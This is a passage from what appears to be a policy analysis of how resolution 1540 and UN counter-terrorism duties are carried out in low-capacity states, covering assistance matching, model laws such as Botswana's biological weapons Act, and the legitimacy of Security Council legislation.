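Governments use the system sparingly. From 2016 to 2022, 35 states made 38 requests, about six a year, and 20 requests remained open. In November 2025 the 1540 Committee reported five new requests that year, while its list had offers from 46 states and 20 organisations. Three weeks earlier, however, the chair had told an open briefing that the five had arrived since October 2024, so the 2025 total may be lower (1540 Committee (2025)). The requests the Committee published during 2025 came from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala (1540 Committee, *What's New?*).

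The backlog appears to be growing. UNICRI's figures for June 2024 show 29 requests, with 14 from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. A year later the 1540 Committee counted 33 requests for matching, from 24 states. It had received four such requests in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025. If both totals count the same thing, the list grew by four while at most four requests arrived, so none came off it.

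The 1540 Committee learns little about what happens to requests for assistance after it passes them on. In the year to November 2024, only two states told it how their requests were progressing. Guinea and Mali asked for assistance in 2018 and still had not sent a first national report eight years later, although they may have wanted help with something other than reporting.

### Why offers outnumber requests

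Offering assistance takes less work than requesting it. A donor can write one letter saying that it trains customs officers and then stay on the list for years. In 2024 the Committee invited all UN members and 39 organisations to update their offers, but by August 2025 only two states and one organisation had done so. Some of the 66 offers may therefore describe programmes that have since changed or lost their funding.

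A request for assistance takes more thought, because somebody has to work out what is missing, connect it to the resolution, and get several ministries and the mission in New York to agree. In a small state, this work often falls to an official who already has too many reports to write. A government can ask for the Committee's help in drafting a request, and officials can also email the experts informally.

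Publicity may discourage some governments from asking for help. The Committee posts requests on its website, so a state that asks for help securing its ports also publicly reveals that they are insecure.

Other governments have better ways to get help. The Committee acknowledges that many states use programmes that existed before 2004, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An official who already works with one of these bodies, or with the American embassy, has little reason to send the Committee a formal request. The number of requests therefore understates the demand for help, though low interest in the subject is surely also part of the reason there are so few.

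Providers may also be offering the wrong kinds of help. The 1540 Committee's *Voluntary assistance offer template* (2024) suggests that they offer drafting, training, equipment, and funding for equipment or outreach. Its examples don't include salaries, spare parts, or the electricity that CTED wanted for West African border posts.

### What changed in November 2024

In November 2024, the Committee replaced its 2018 matching procedures to share requests, process responses and deliver help faster. It published a new request form in January 2025. Its new form for providers follows the structure of the 1540 matrix. Providers can mark which of 32 activities they support, whether they would work on the law or on enforcement, and whether their help concerns nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They can also note limits on the regions or languages they cover.

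This should make it easier to find a provider for a specific gap. Benin, for example, could look for an organisation that trains licensing officers in French rather than read 66 general offers. But the full grid has about 900 boxes. A provider can skip the details by ticking "all items below" or by sending a memorandum instead, which would leave the Committee with offers as vague as the ones it had before.

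The form also omits things that matter to states without a weapons-related industry. It has separate rows for control lists, licensing and technology sent by email, but none for trans-shipment, which appears only in a heading. There is no field for how long the help will last, who will pay for maintenance or how anyone will check the results.

The revision shows no sign yet of increasing the number of requests. The Committee received four requests for matching in 2024, and the five requests it reported in 2025 probably included some for help with drafting from the Committee itself. A year is too short to judge the speed of delivery, since a training project can take that long to arrange. A better test would be to compare the median time between a request and the first day of a project before and after the revision.

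### Outputs and results

An output is what the donor delivers, and a result is what the partner country then does with it:

| Kind of help | Typical output | Result that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Training customs officers | Number who finish a course | Suspicious cargo held and correctly identified |
| Setting up a licensing office | Staff trained, software installed | Risky applications refused or questioned |
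| Supplying a scanner | Machine delivered | Hours in use, illegal goods found |
| Drafting a law | Law passed | Cases investigated and prosecuted |

Donors mostly report outputs, such as attendance at training courses, which they control and can count within a budget year. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, reported that a four-day course it ran with India in February 2026 brought together over 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia, Namibia and Tanzania, or about two or three per country. The attendance figure does not measure how much the officials learned or whether they later inspected any containers.

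UN counter-terrorism work has the same problem on a larger scale. The United Nations' 2019 report says a fund for youth projects benefited more than 90,000 people in 39 countries, and counts more than 150 UNESCO activities to prevent extremism. It doesn't estimate how many people would have turned to violence without them, and such an estimate would be extremely difficult to make. The UN set up a working group on funding, monitoring and evaluation to measure its impact better.

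Staff turnover can quickly undo the gains from donor-funded training. Suppose a donor trains 40 customs officers, and a fifth of those still in the job leave each year. After five years, only about 13 remain. The service could keep 40 trained officers by training eight replacements a year, but it would need its own instructors and a budget for them.

Donated equipment also costs money to run. Over ten years, the owner of a hypothetical $2 million scanner that needs $200,000 a year for repairs, software and operators will spend as much on it as the donor did. If the customs service cannot pay, the scanner may stop working soon after the warranty ends, even though the donor has recorded a successful delivery.

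Results can mislead too, because a quiet port with good controls may go years without a seizure, and officers under pressure to show results could hold harmless cargo. Donors could avoid this problem by sending a test shipment with suspicious papers and checking whether anybody opens it.

### What auditors have found

In the early 2000s the White House began to grade federal programmes, and OMB's *Export Control Assistance* records that EXBS received the highest grade, "Effective". According to the assessment, independent evaluations had found no major flaws in the programme's design, and a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found no problems in its financial management.

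These findings suggest that waste was limited, but they provide little evidence about smuggling. A programme can have a sensible design and clean accounts while the officers it trains are transferred to other jobs. The government was also evaluating its own work.

GAO was less satisfied in 2007. *Nonproliferation*, its audit of American efforts against nuclear smuggling networks such as Khan's, called in its full title for better data on proliferation risks and programme results. The audit examined how EXBS and a similar energy department programme analysed each country's risk, and charted American spending on export control aid from 2003 to 2006. The United States could therefore report how much it had spent more easily than what the spending had achieved. EXBS may have improved its records in the almost twenty years since.

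In 2025 GAO summarised its work on another State Department bureau, which funds foreign police and anti-drug programmes. It described problems with how the department managed performance, monitored and evaluated projects, and guarded against fraud, and its reports contained 16 recommendations. These findings don't apply directly to EXBS. But the bureau and EXBS do similar work, such as training foreign law enforcement officers, so EXBS probably hasn't found an easy way to measure results either.

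The evidence for the UN programmes is even weaker, because the 2019 report on how to assess them came from the UN itself. It mostly describes new projects and better coordination between offices. Coordination is useful if it spares a small ministry from hosting three similar workshops, but it doesn't show that the workshops helped.

### Malaysia and the Philippines over the long run

Malaysia has one of the longer records of receiving help with export controls. Donors helped create its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which the government could adapt 15 years later to AI chips, a product nobody had in mind when the law passed.

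Enforcement was less reliable, and a North Korean arms business was still operating in Malaysia years after the Act passed. Officials already had a law and a licensing system, so more help with drafting or basic training would probably not have prevented this. Malaysia can pay its own licensing officers, unlike many low-capacity states, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen in Malawi or Chad once a donor left.

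The Philippines, which is poorer, passed a similar law in 2015. It has since tested its export controls in a peer review with Singapore, and the Committee published the outcome in January 2025. In March 2026 it hosted two export control meetings in Manila, one for Southeast Asian governments and one with Japan. The Philippines has exchanged staff and ideas with its neighbours for a decade, so it has done more than pass a law for show. But peer reviews and conferences are outputs, and they do not show how often officials refuse a licence.

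Six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations now have national export control laws, according to UNODA. Donors contributed to this progress, but so did some countries' interest in buying and making advanced electronics, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Long-term records of individual officials are even rarer. The Committee's list of national contacts gives a rough idea of turnover. Singapore and Qatar each updated their entries twice in 2025, so rich countries' contacts change too, although some updates may only have corrected a telephone number. A rich state usually has other staff who can take over, but if the only trained person in a small ministry leaves, a donor may have to start again.

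### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US government paused most foreign aid for 90 days, and that July it closed USAID, its main development agency. EXBS belongs to the State Department and did not close with USAID, but poorer states lost development projects that could have supported security work. The Committee has long suggested adding 1540 projects to wider programmes for customs, transport safety or public health, which is harder when those programmes disappear.

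American money had also paid for an issue of a journal on how to carry out the resolution. UNICRI's *1540 Compass Issue 3* (2024) names a State Department official as the sponsor's representative. A single donor's decision can therefore affect the advice available to officials as well as the equipment in their ports.

UN cost-cutting had reduced staff at UNOCT, and in March 2026 the 1540 Committee had only six of its nine experts. That month, UN bodies and regional coordinators met to discuss sharing costs in what UNODA called an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". They considered joint workshops, lending each other specialists and holding events back to back, but noted that their different financial and administrative rules made this difficult. In February, organisations working in Latin America and the Caribbean had met in Washington to review unanswered requests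 and see how they could use the available money better.

These savings could do some good, since donors had been duplicating each other's work for years. A small ministry would probably rather host one joint mission than three separate ones. But competition for funds may also do harm by steering assistance toward training and workshops. Participants at the March meeting stressed the need to show donors measurable results, and the numbers of people trained and workshops held are the quickest to measure.

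The number of outreach events has not obviously fallen. The Committee took part in 32 in 2024 and in 26 between August 2025 and March 2026, a faster rate. Other organisations host most of these events, so attending them costs the Committee relatively little. Cuts are more likely to affect follow-up visits, maintenance contracts and advisers who stay for months, which cost more and add fewer events to the count. It is too early to measure the cuts' effect on enforcement, because a licensing officer trained in 2024 may still be at work in 2026.

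New providers have taken on some of the training. China hosted a course for national contacts in Beijing in June 2024, and India's 2026 course was the second in an annual series for Asian and African officials. UNOCT has been a provider under the 1540 system since 2019, according to its *Open briefing for Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025). None of this clearly replaces a donor that supplies equipment and helps build a licensing office from scratch.

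### What seems to last

Help seems most likely to last when it supports work that an agency already does and will keep paying for. A customs service has a reason to repair a scanner that finds drugs and untaxed cigarettes every week, and the operators stay in practice for the rare nuclear case. In its 2009 review, the Committee recognised that tying its projects to broader national aims might help. The Pacific network against drug smuggling is an encouraging example, although its success against drugs does not prove that it could catch a weapons broker.

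A permanent office with its own budget also seems to matter more than the number of courses its staff attend. Malaysia could extend its controls to AI chips because its licensing system was still running. Regular exchanges with neighbouring countries are cheap and may also help. In November 2025 Botswana and South Africa held a joint exercise on export and border controls, which gives Botswana's officials contacts they can call after the trainers leave.

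The evidence for these features is weak. It comes from a few countries and from the judgement of people who work in the field, and audits of EXBS and similar programmes identify missing data better than they explain success. Donors also choose which governments they work with, so their programmes will look more effective than they are if donors prefer cooperative governments, and less effective if they concentrate on dangerous places.

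A donor could reduce this problem without spending much more. If it planned to equip ten similar ports over five years, it could choose the order by lottery and compare the ports that had received help with those still waiting. It could also return three years after each project ended to check how many of the trained officers still worked there and whether the scanner was in use.

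## Do model laws help states that lack legal drafters?

A trained customs officer still needs a law to apply, and some small states employ no professional legal drafters. International organisations therefore offer model laws, which are ready-made texts that a government can adapt and pass.

### How few drafters there are

In February 2010, 12 Pacific jurisdictions had 41 local lawyers between them who drafted laws every day, 11 of them in private practice. Kiribati, Niue and Tuvalu had none. *Challenges Faced by Legislative Drafters in Samoa and Other USP Member Countries* (Fa’asau 2012), written by a government drafter in Samoa, gives these figures. Most of the drafters had less than three years' training and experience, and a Fijian colleague of Fa’asau's estimated that it takes about five years to become reasonably experienced.

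More training would not have been enough. At least 107 people completed the region's diploma in legislative drafting between 1998 and 2009. Some came from outside the 12 jurisdictions or did other legal work, but the gap between 107 graduates and 41 drafters suggests that many graduates never became drafters or soon left. Pay is one likely reason. A state solicitor in Samoa earned about 27,000 tala a year, while a private consultant could earn 50,000 to more than 100,000 tala for a one-month drafting project.

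Senior Commonwealth officials discussed the shortage of legal drafters at length in October 2004, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat, and asked for training programmes. Fiji Global News' *Fiji's Legal System in Crisis* reports that Attorney-General Graham Leung had only two senior drafters and a small group of junior lawyers to review or rewrite about 40 laws. A bill on biological weapons has to compete with those laws for the same drafters' time.

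Governments often hire foreign consultants instead, with mixed results. Samoa's attorney-general complained that many of the consultants' drafts failed basic quality tests and created extra work for his office.

### Who writes the templates

In November 2001, the Security Council told its Counter-Terrorism Committee to explore preparing model laws, according to the International Peace Institute's *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED)*. The Commonwealth Secretariat issued model provisions on terrorism in 2002. In 2009 it joined UNODC and the IMF in publishing a template on money laundering and terrorist financing for countries with common-law systems, which descend from English law.

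There are several templates for laws on biological weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross published *A Model Law* (2005), which focuses on crimes. VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments carry out weapons treaties, wrote a longer Sample Act that also covers licensing. In March 2023, it added a Model Law for both the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists this newer law among its resources.

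The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is more cautious about states copying model provisions. A legal notice in its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) states that the kit's provisions illustrate how a law can work and are not meant to be included in national drafts. This is sensible legal advice, but it is least useful to a government that has no drafter to turn the illustration into a bill.

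Regional bodies can save more work. Central Africa's 2016 regulation on terrorist financing, for example, meant that member states did not each have to draft their own definition of the crime. Caribbean governments have relied more on cooperation between their drafting offices. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth backs Caribbean network of legislative drafters* describes an August 2011 seminar in Barbados that aimed to connect these offices and support harmonised laws. Caribbean officials have since asked for a licensing framework and a control list, so the network evidently did not meet all their drafting needs.

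### Botswana's biological weapons law

Botswana's *Biological and Toxin Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) closely resembles VERTIC's Sample Act. Some of the resemblance comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, from which both texts take their definition of a weapon. But the two are also similar in passages that the Convention doesn't contain, such as the criteria for listing dangerous agents, and Botswana later named VERTIC as a partner for further legal drafting. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that Botswana's drafters copied from the Sample Act.

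The main parts of the two texts compare as follows:

| Part of the law | What the template offers | What Botswana enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The Convention's definition of a biological weapon | Nearly the same words, with references to Botswana's own authority and board |
| Offences | A list of banned acts, from making a weapon to preparing to use one | A similar list; since 2022 these acts count as terrorism |
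| Licensing | A ban on handling listed items without a licence, and end-user certificates for exports | The ban, but no end-user certificates; regulations are to set the fees, forms and conditions |
| Penalties | Left for each country to decide | 1 million pula, 20 years in prison or both for unlicensed handling; up to life for theft or tampering, or death if somebody dies |
| Control lists | Lists of agents and of equipment, with a duty to explain the criteria | Agents and toxins only, with criteria but no duty to explain them |

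In an end-user certificate, the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. Without one, a licensing officer has less to check when a foreign laboratory orders a dangerous culture. The missing equipment list matters too, because someone who wants to grow bacteria in bulk needs a fermenter as well as a sample.

Many of Botswana's neighbours have similar gaps. *Export Controls over Biological Weapons-Related Materials in Africa* (Walsh and Drobysz, 2024) examined the laws of 25 African states. It found that 80% had some licensing or other control on relevant exports, but only 38% had a control list and 8%, or two states, required end-user certificates. Many of the existing controls were in health or environmental laws and covered few items. Laws written specifically for the Biological Weapons Convention often concentrated on crimes and left out re-export, transit and trans-shipment. Botswana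 did better on trans-shipment and brokering, since its Act requires a licence for both.

Walsh works for VERTIC and Drobysz used to direct its legal programme, so they have an interest in showing that countries need this kind of help. Their figures are still useful because anyone can check them against the published laws.

### What happened after the Act passed

Botswana already had an authority for chemical weapons, set up by its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2014). The law that replaced the Act, *Chapter 24:04*, made the authority responsible for nuclear material and dangerous biological agents as well. One office for three kinds of weapon is reasonable for a country of about 2.5 million people.

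| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | The first chemical weapons Act takes effect and creates the authority |
| 29 June 2018 | The biological weapons Act takes effect |
| August 2021 | A team from several agencies starts work on a national plan |
| 25 February 2022 | Parliament replaces the main section on offences |
| 2022 to 2024 | Period in which the draft plan schedules staffing, a budget, regulations and control lists |
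| November 2025 | Botswana and South Africa hold an exercise on export and border controls |
| No public record | Regulations under the biological weapons Act, a licence or a prosecution |

Botswana's *Draft National Plan of Action* shows how much work remained four years after the Act took effect. The authority still had to assess its staffing needs, fill its posts, get a budget approved and identify the materials it would control. It planned to ask foreign partners for money. Officials also planned to draft the regulations and publish them in the government gazette.

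The Act defines a "controlled" agent as one that appears on the board's control list. Until the board makes that list, nobody can break the law by handling or stealing a controlled agent, however severe the penalty on paper. But if the board published the list before the authority could issue licences, an ordinary hospital laboratory might have no legal way to keep its samples.

The ban on biological weapons themselves needs no list and no licensing office, so it could work from the first day. This helps explain why the 1540 Committee has recorded many more prohibitions than export controls.

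Botswana may have issued regulations without publicising them, and the lack of a prosecution could mean that nobody there has tried to make a biological weapon. The lack of any visible licence is stronger evidence that the law is not being applied, because legitimate laboratories should need licences regularly. Botswana is also an upper-middle-income country with a functioning civil service. A poorer state that adopted the same text would probably take longer to implement it.

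### Does a template make cooperation easier?

Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so shared definitions can remove one reason to refuse a request. Shared definitions also help investigators request evidence from other countries without a long argument about what the offence covers. Easier cooperation across borders is the best argument for model laws, because a smuggling network can spread its work over several countries, as A. Q. Khan's did.

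National changes to a model law can undo some of its benefit. Botswana's Act allows the death penalty if a theft of controlled agents causes a death. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that the government could not send a murder suspect to Botswana without a promise that Botswana would not execute him. South Africa would presumably need a similar promise in a biological weapons case, even if the two countries defined the crime identically.

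The savings in time and money are plausible but harder to measure. A template costs the government nothing, and a consultant who starts from one should need fewer weeks. However, Botswana's slowest work came after the law passed, and Malaysia took six years over its export control law mainly because it gave the subject low priority. If drafting accounts for only a small part of the delay, even an excellent template will not make enforcement start much sooner.

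### Poor fit and broad offences

A clause that works in one legal system may fail in another. In 1993, Samoa's Court of Appeal struck down a rule that treated foreign laboratory reports on drugs as conclusive evidence, because it breached the right to a fair trial. When Samoa drafted a chemical weapons bill in 2010, the government wanted courts to accept an analyst's certificate as evidence. Fa’asau explains that the drafter should add a provision letting the court call the analyst for questioning. A government with no drafter might copy the original clause and discover the problem only when its first prosecution failed.

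Drafters also check whether a law is practical. If a bill creates an expert body, for example, Fa'asau recommends asking whether the country has enough qualified people to sit on it. Ministries don't always welcome the question, because they may want a law mainly to show that the government is dealing with an issue. A template makes that kind of law easier to produce.

Terrorism offences carry a more serious risk. Botswana's list of offences begins with anyone who "intentionally releases biological agents or toxins", and that clause does not mention harm or a hostile purpose. Read literally, it would cover a farmer who sprays crops with a bacterial pesticide. Botswana's *Biological and Toxin Weapons (Prohibition) (Amendment) Act, 2022* made every offence on the list an act of terrorism. The Act also refers to the definition of terrorism in the country's counter-terrorism law, so a court would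 probably not convict the farmer. But police can arrest and hold someone long before a judge interprets the clause. CTED had the same worry about broad definitions in West Africa. A badly worded template could spread the problem to a dozen countries at once.

The amendment also placed the financing of biological weapons under the existing offence of terrorist financing, so investigators who already handled such cases could take it on. FATF pressure may have encouraged this change, since Botswana was rapidly improving its technical grades at the time. The amendment deleted the Act's separate definition of proliferation financing, but an online version of the Act still includes it. A small legal office has to keep its published laws up to date as well as write new ones, and a template doesn't help with the updating.

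### Smaller drafts and borrowed lists

A government can adopt only the parts of a model law it needs. Walsh and Drobysz describe several options, including a general law on dual-use trade, a biological weapons law that includes export controls, and amendments to existing acts. Amendments may suit a small state best, since its customs law already gives officers powers at the border and the state may need to add only a few sections on brokering and end users.

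Borrowing a control list can save work that is even more specialised than legal drafting. Neither resolution 1540 nor its Committee requires a particular list, as the WTO notes, and several groups of states have published their own. Botswana's plan mentions the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. A country can adopt such a list as it stands on a given date, but that version will slowly go out of date. Or it can adopt all future changes automatically, which saves work but lets foreign officials change what is illegal at home, and some constitutions may not allow that. Either way, someone at the port still has to recognise the listed goods.

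The 1540 Committee has moved towards guidance that states can adapt. In September 2025 it adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide, which covers the export controls required by paragraph 3(d) of the resolution and is available in all six official UN languages. The United States counted the guide as a key milestone at the Security Council briefing in March 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er* (2026). It is too early to tell whether any government has used it to write a law. The Committee also agreed to a pilot project to give states examples of laws from different regions and legal systems. Real laws may be more useful than a model law, because officials can ask the country that passed one whether it works.

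Direct drafting help can replace a model law. According to MFAT's *PCO Legislative Drafting Assistance to Pacific Nations Evaluation Report*, New Zealand's parliamentary drafters wrote or substantially redrafted 20 laws and regulations for Niue, five for the Cook Islands and two for Tokelau. This costs more than sending a document, but the drafter can ask questions and reject clauses that won't fit. Samoa adopted an inexpensive safeguard in 2008, when it issued a drafting handbook that binds foreign consultants as well as its own staff.

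### From a statute to a working office

A model law helps most with the first step towards enforcement, which is passing a law. It can also help with the second step by naming an agency and giving it powers, but it cannot give the agency a budget. The National Assembly of Kenya's *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) is an ambitious example. It provides in one text for a control list, a committee with a secretariat and a director, registration of traders, end-use controls and licences. It leaves less to later regulations than Botswana's Act does. Kenya will still have to find people who can tell an ordinary pump from one built for a weapons plant.

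For a smaller state, the order in which parts of a law take effect may matter more than how complete the text is. In Samoa, a law can be written to take effect only when the government publishes a notice in its newspaper. A government with the same power could bring the ban on weapons into force at once and hold back the licensing sections until it has a list, a form and an officer to process applications. Donors could pay for all three as part of the drafting project, instead of counting the project as finished when parliament votes.

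## What happens when security priorities are set from outside?

A government can borrow the text of a law, but every year it has to decide whether to fund and staff the office that applies it. If the duty mainly protects other countries, a government short of money will probably give that office little, even if it accepted the duty sincerely and its own country faces some danger too. For this to happen, it only has to give priority to the threats that most trouble its own people.

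### Small budgets and nearer threats

The African Union has blamed weak implementation of resolution 1540 on competing priorities and a shortage of experts and money. *Resolution 1540 and the African Continental Free Trade Area*, a policy paper by the UN disarmament office and the South African Institute of International Affairs, lists small arms, drug trafficking, terrorism and illicit financial flows as more immediate concerns. For Africa, the 1540 Committee's 2022 review recorded 27% of the possible border and export controls and 24% of the possible measures for securing materials, a little over half the worldwide rates.

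Thirty-two African states had named a national contact for the resolution, and almost 70% of these contacts worked in foreign or defence ministries. Governments elsewhere also often choose contacts from these ministries. But the controls also depend on the ministries of trade, transport and agriculture, which may rarely discuss them.

RUSI's *Finding (Good) Reasons to Comply* describes a similar choice about enforcing sanctions on North Korea. To a government facing corruption, organised crime or war, a few North Korean doctors or builders seem a trivial problem, and their link to a weapons programme is indirect. A minister may conclude that neglecting violent crime would do more harm than failing to send home a few dozen workers.

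RUSI gives no budget figures, and comparable ones are hard to find because one customs officer's salary covers many duties. How officials use their time is better evidence. Examples include African governments' fuller reporting on small arms and the Pacific police network against drug smuggling. But a government can care about a threat and still lack the people or stability to act on it, as the missing recruitment laws in West Africa suggest.

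### The Securing the Future Initiative

The Securing the Future Initiative reviewed the Security Council's counter-terrorism work since 2001. Two American research groups ran it, largely with European government money. They held 14 events and heard from more than 500 people in governments, the UN and civil society. Fink, one of the project's leaders, later summarised the results in The Global Observatory. The project found that states that wanted to manage threats but lacked the capacity faced too many demands and received too little support, and that the system routinely sidelined regional priorities, particularly in Africa.

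*Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11* (Rosand, Millar and Fink, 2022) gives some of the reasons. Recent resolutions can run to more than ten pages, and some participants found them too technical for governments that were already overstretched. Several UN bodies may visit the same country with separate programmes. Even some staff at CTED doubted that under-resourced governments read its long assessment reports.

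The participants were not a random sample, so the project can't show how common these complaints are. It does show that both people inside the system and its critics make them.

In *Lessons from Africa*, a brief for the same project, Lucey (2022) argues that the AU spends a lot of time and money on a framework that mainly reflects the concerns of the Global North. Lucey, a researcher at a South African institute, points out that armed groups in Africa often grow out of local grievances, even when they use the name of Islamic State.

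Lucey overstates part of this case by writing that al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, and other regional groups have not been the subject of Council resolutions or action. In 2019 the Council restricted exports of bomb components and certain chemicals to Somalia because of al-Shabaab's attacks, as UNODA and SAIIA note.

### Did the Council have the right to legislate?

Some governments object to the cost of carrying out these duties and to how the Council created them. Under a treaty, they could have declined to join.

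Six days before the vote on resolution 1540, the UN Security Council held an open debate at the request of six countries, including South Africa and Mexico. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the president asked each to take no more than four minutes, according to the record of the Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). The Philippine ambassador said that his country had "nothing to proliferate" but would carry the same obligations as countries that had something to proliferate, and that "those who are bound should be heard."

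Algeria accepted that the Security Council had to act, but said the UN Charter gave it no mandate to legislate for the world. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures. Pakistan complained that the five permanent members had negotiated the draft for five months. India was not on the Council, but its ambassador rejected "externally prescribed norms" that conflicted with India's constitution, interests or sovereignty (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*).

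The sponsors replied that the threat was urgent and that only the Council could act quickly enough. Britain warned that nobody knew how long a treaty would take or whether states would agree on one. Pakistan thought the danger might be real but was not imminent, which would have left time to negotiate.

Urgency was a reasonable argument for bypassing a treaty in 2004, but it is a weaker one for a duty still in force 22 years later. Every UN member had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, which qualifies the complaint that states never consented. Critics doubt, however, that this agreement covered general laws with no end date.

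Many of the critics still supported the resolution. The UN Security Council record of the vote lists the Philippines as a sponsor, and Algeria, Angola, Benin and Pakistan voted in favour. The sponsors had revised the draft three times. *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from Pakistan's Permanent Mission to the UN, explains that these revisions made Pakistan's vote possible, although Pakistan still held that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

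Rosand and colleagues report that unease about the Council's role as a "global legislator" largely faded after the rise of Islamic State, which made almost every government feel threatened. In 2014, resolution 2178 on foreign terrorist fighters attracted more co-sponsors than any earlier Council resolution except one. Co-sponsorship is good evidence that states accepted the rule, but it requires almost nothing of them, so it does little to show that they would commit resources to enforcing it.

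Rosand and colleagues propose that any future duty binding every state should require sponsorship by two-thirds of the UN's members, or 129 of 193. They also suggest that new counter-terrorism resolutions should lapse after at most five years unless the Council renews them. These changes would address much of the complaint about consent but would not give small ministries more staff.

### Poorer states' voice in FATF

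Most poorer countries have no vote on FATF's standards. FATF admits countries it considers strategically important, based on factors such as population, economic output and the size of the banking sector. Decisions need consensus, so each member can in effect block a change, but the regional bodies cannot. U4 cites research suggesting that these bodies work disproportionately on checking compliance rather than shaping the standards.

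FATF grey-listed the Pacific state of Vanuatu after a bad evaluation in 2015, and Australian and American banks closed their accounts there. Parliament quickly amended the law. One commentator says the rules for Vanuatu's banks and exporters became tighter than those in Australia or Canada. FATF then removed the country from its list, but the European Commission kept it on a separate one. Vanuatu probably acted quickly more because its banking links were under threat than because anyone there had decided that money laundering was an urgent problem.

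In 2019 the AU's executive arm recommended that it apply for observer status at FATF. FACTI, an international panel on illicit finance, went further in 2021 and proposed a governing body with universal representation, organised into constituencies of countries. Opponents of equal voting worry that it would weaken the standards, which is a reasonable concern because governments that profit from financial secrecy could vote for laxer rules. But constituencies need not give every jurisdiction an equal vote, and poorer states might use their influence to change the order in which they introduce the rules instead of weakening them.

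It is hard to know how many poorer governments want such a change. U4 found little research on their views, and FATF holds many of its meetings in private.

### Who benefits, and who should pay?

Poor states also suffer from the dangers these rules address. The AU's counter-terrorism centre recorded more than 3,400 attacks and 13,900 deaths in Africa in 2024, according to UN Geneva's *Security Council debates growing terrorism threat in Africa* (2025). In the same debate, Algeria's foreign minister described terrorism as a threat "to which no one is immune" (UN Press). Weapons materials are a local concern too. In 2016, Moroccan authorities warned about chemical and biological agents at a site linked to Islamic State.

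Terrorism is therefore a problem for African states as well as rich ones, but the Council's measures may not be the ones African states need most. Speakers in the 2025 debate called for responses suited to local conditions. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism in Africa* (2025) lists questions from the meeting's concept note, including how the Council could support AU initiatives while ensuring African leadership, and how to make funding predictable. A government can support a rule's aim and still want different measures or more help.

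The best argument for universal duties is that smugglers and financiers could move to any exempt state, as traffickers moved from Dubai to Malaysia. However, a state whose controls mostly protect other states has little reason to pay for them. Suppose a cargo inspection unit would cost an island $300,000 a year and prevent $2 million in expected harm, of which only $50,000 would fall on the island. The world would gain overall, but the island would lose $250,000 a year if it paid the full cost itself.

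A universal duty can therefore make sense even where the poorest states can't realistically be expected to fund it. Other countries could pay part of the cost or threaten the island with a larger loss. They could also help design a unit that does something the island already wants.

### Tying a duty to a domestic aim

RUSI suggests several ways governments could benefit from enforcing the North Korea sanctions. A more transparent company register can expose local criminals as well as North Korean fronts. Open military procurement discourages both secret arms deals and corruption, and action against North Korean wildlife smugglers protects local biodiversity. RUSI argues that stressing these benefits will often work better than threats or appeals to principle, but it does not measure the effect.

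Much depends on how far the two jobs overlap. A rough comparison suggests where they do:

| What the state wants | Work that serves both aims | Work that the security duty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Customs revenue | Checking importers, documents and cargo | Recognising dual-use goods; licensing exports |
| Port security | Guards, scanners and control of access | Tracing brokers whose goods never enter the port |
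| Disease surveillance | Knowing which laboratories hold dangerous microbes | Checking foreign buyers of cultures and equipment |
| Trade in advanced goods | Assuring suppliers that buyers are genuine | Checking transit cargo bound for other countries |

The last column lists much of the specialised work that low-capacity states already struggle to do. A government that wants customs revenue has a reason to keep inspectors at the port, but not necessarily to teach them to recognise centrifuge parts. Donors may still have to pay for that training, or a regional office could provide it for several countries.

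Linking a security duty to a domestic programme can also harm the programme. Rosand and colleagues describe fears among UN development and humanitarian bodies that counter-terrorism will take over their work. A health ministry might reasonably want a register of dangerous microbes but object if a security agency began to decide which diseases the ministry monitored.

### Using Africa's free trade area

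UNODA and SAIIA propose linking resolution 1540 to the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to reduce trade barriers across the continent. Trading under it officially began in January 2021. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Freer trade and industrial growth will increase demand for dual-use goods. Forecasts suggest that the agreement will raise trade within Africa by 40%.
2. African importers and governments will have to show that they can keep these goods away from weapons makers.
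3. The agreement already requires its members to cooperate on customs and transit, so its institutions could also help them harmonise export controls.
4. Article 27 of its protocol on goods lets members take action to meet their UN Charter obligations on peace and security, so the controls need not conflict with free trade.

A trade or health minister might care about security controls because they can affect vaccine production. An African plan aims to raise local production from 1% of the doses the continent needs to 60% by 2040. Vaccine plants use fermenters and microbial cultures, and exporting countries control some of these because they could also help make weapons. A country may obtain these goods more easily if its government can vouch for the buyer.

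Article 27 removes a possible legal conflict but provides no staff or money. Trade ministers also want goods to clear the border quickly, while control officers need time to check them. A shared list of goods that need a licence could reduce delays because traders could check it in advance, but the benefits would go mainly to countries with growing industries. Chad or Somalia would have less advanced trade to protect and fewer officials to run the system.

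UNODA and SAIIA recommend model control lists, common licensing guidelines and training, possibly through a 2022 agreement between the trade area's secretariat and the World Customs Organization. The paper reports no measured results for these proposals. A useful test would compare licence decisions, seizures and border delays before and after a group of countries adopted the same controls.

### A Caribbean list and a Namibian request

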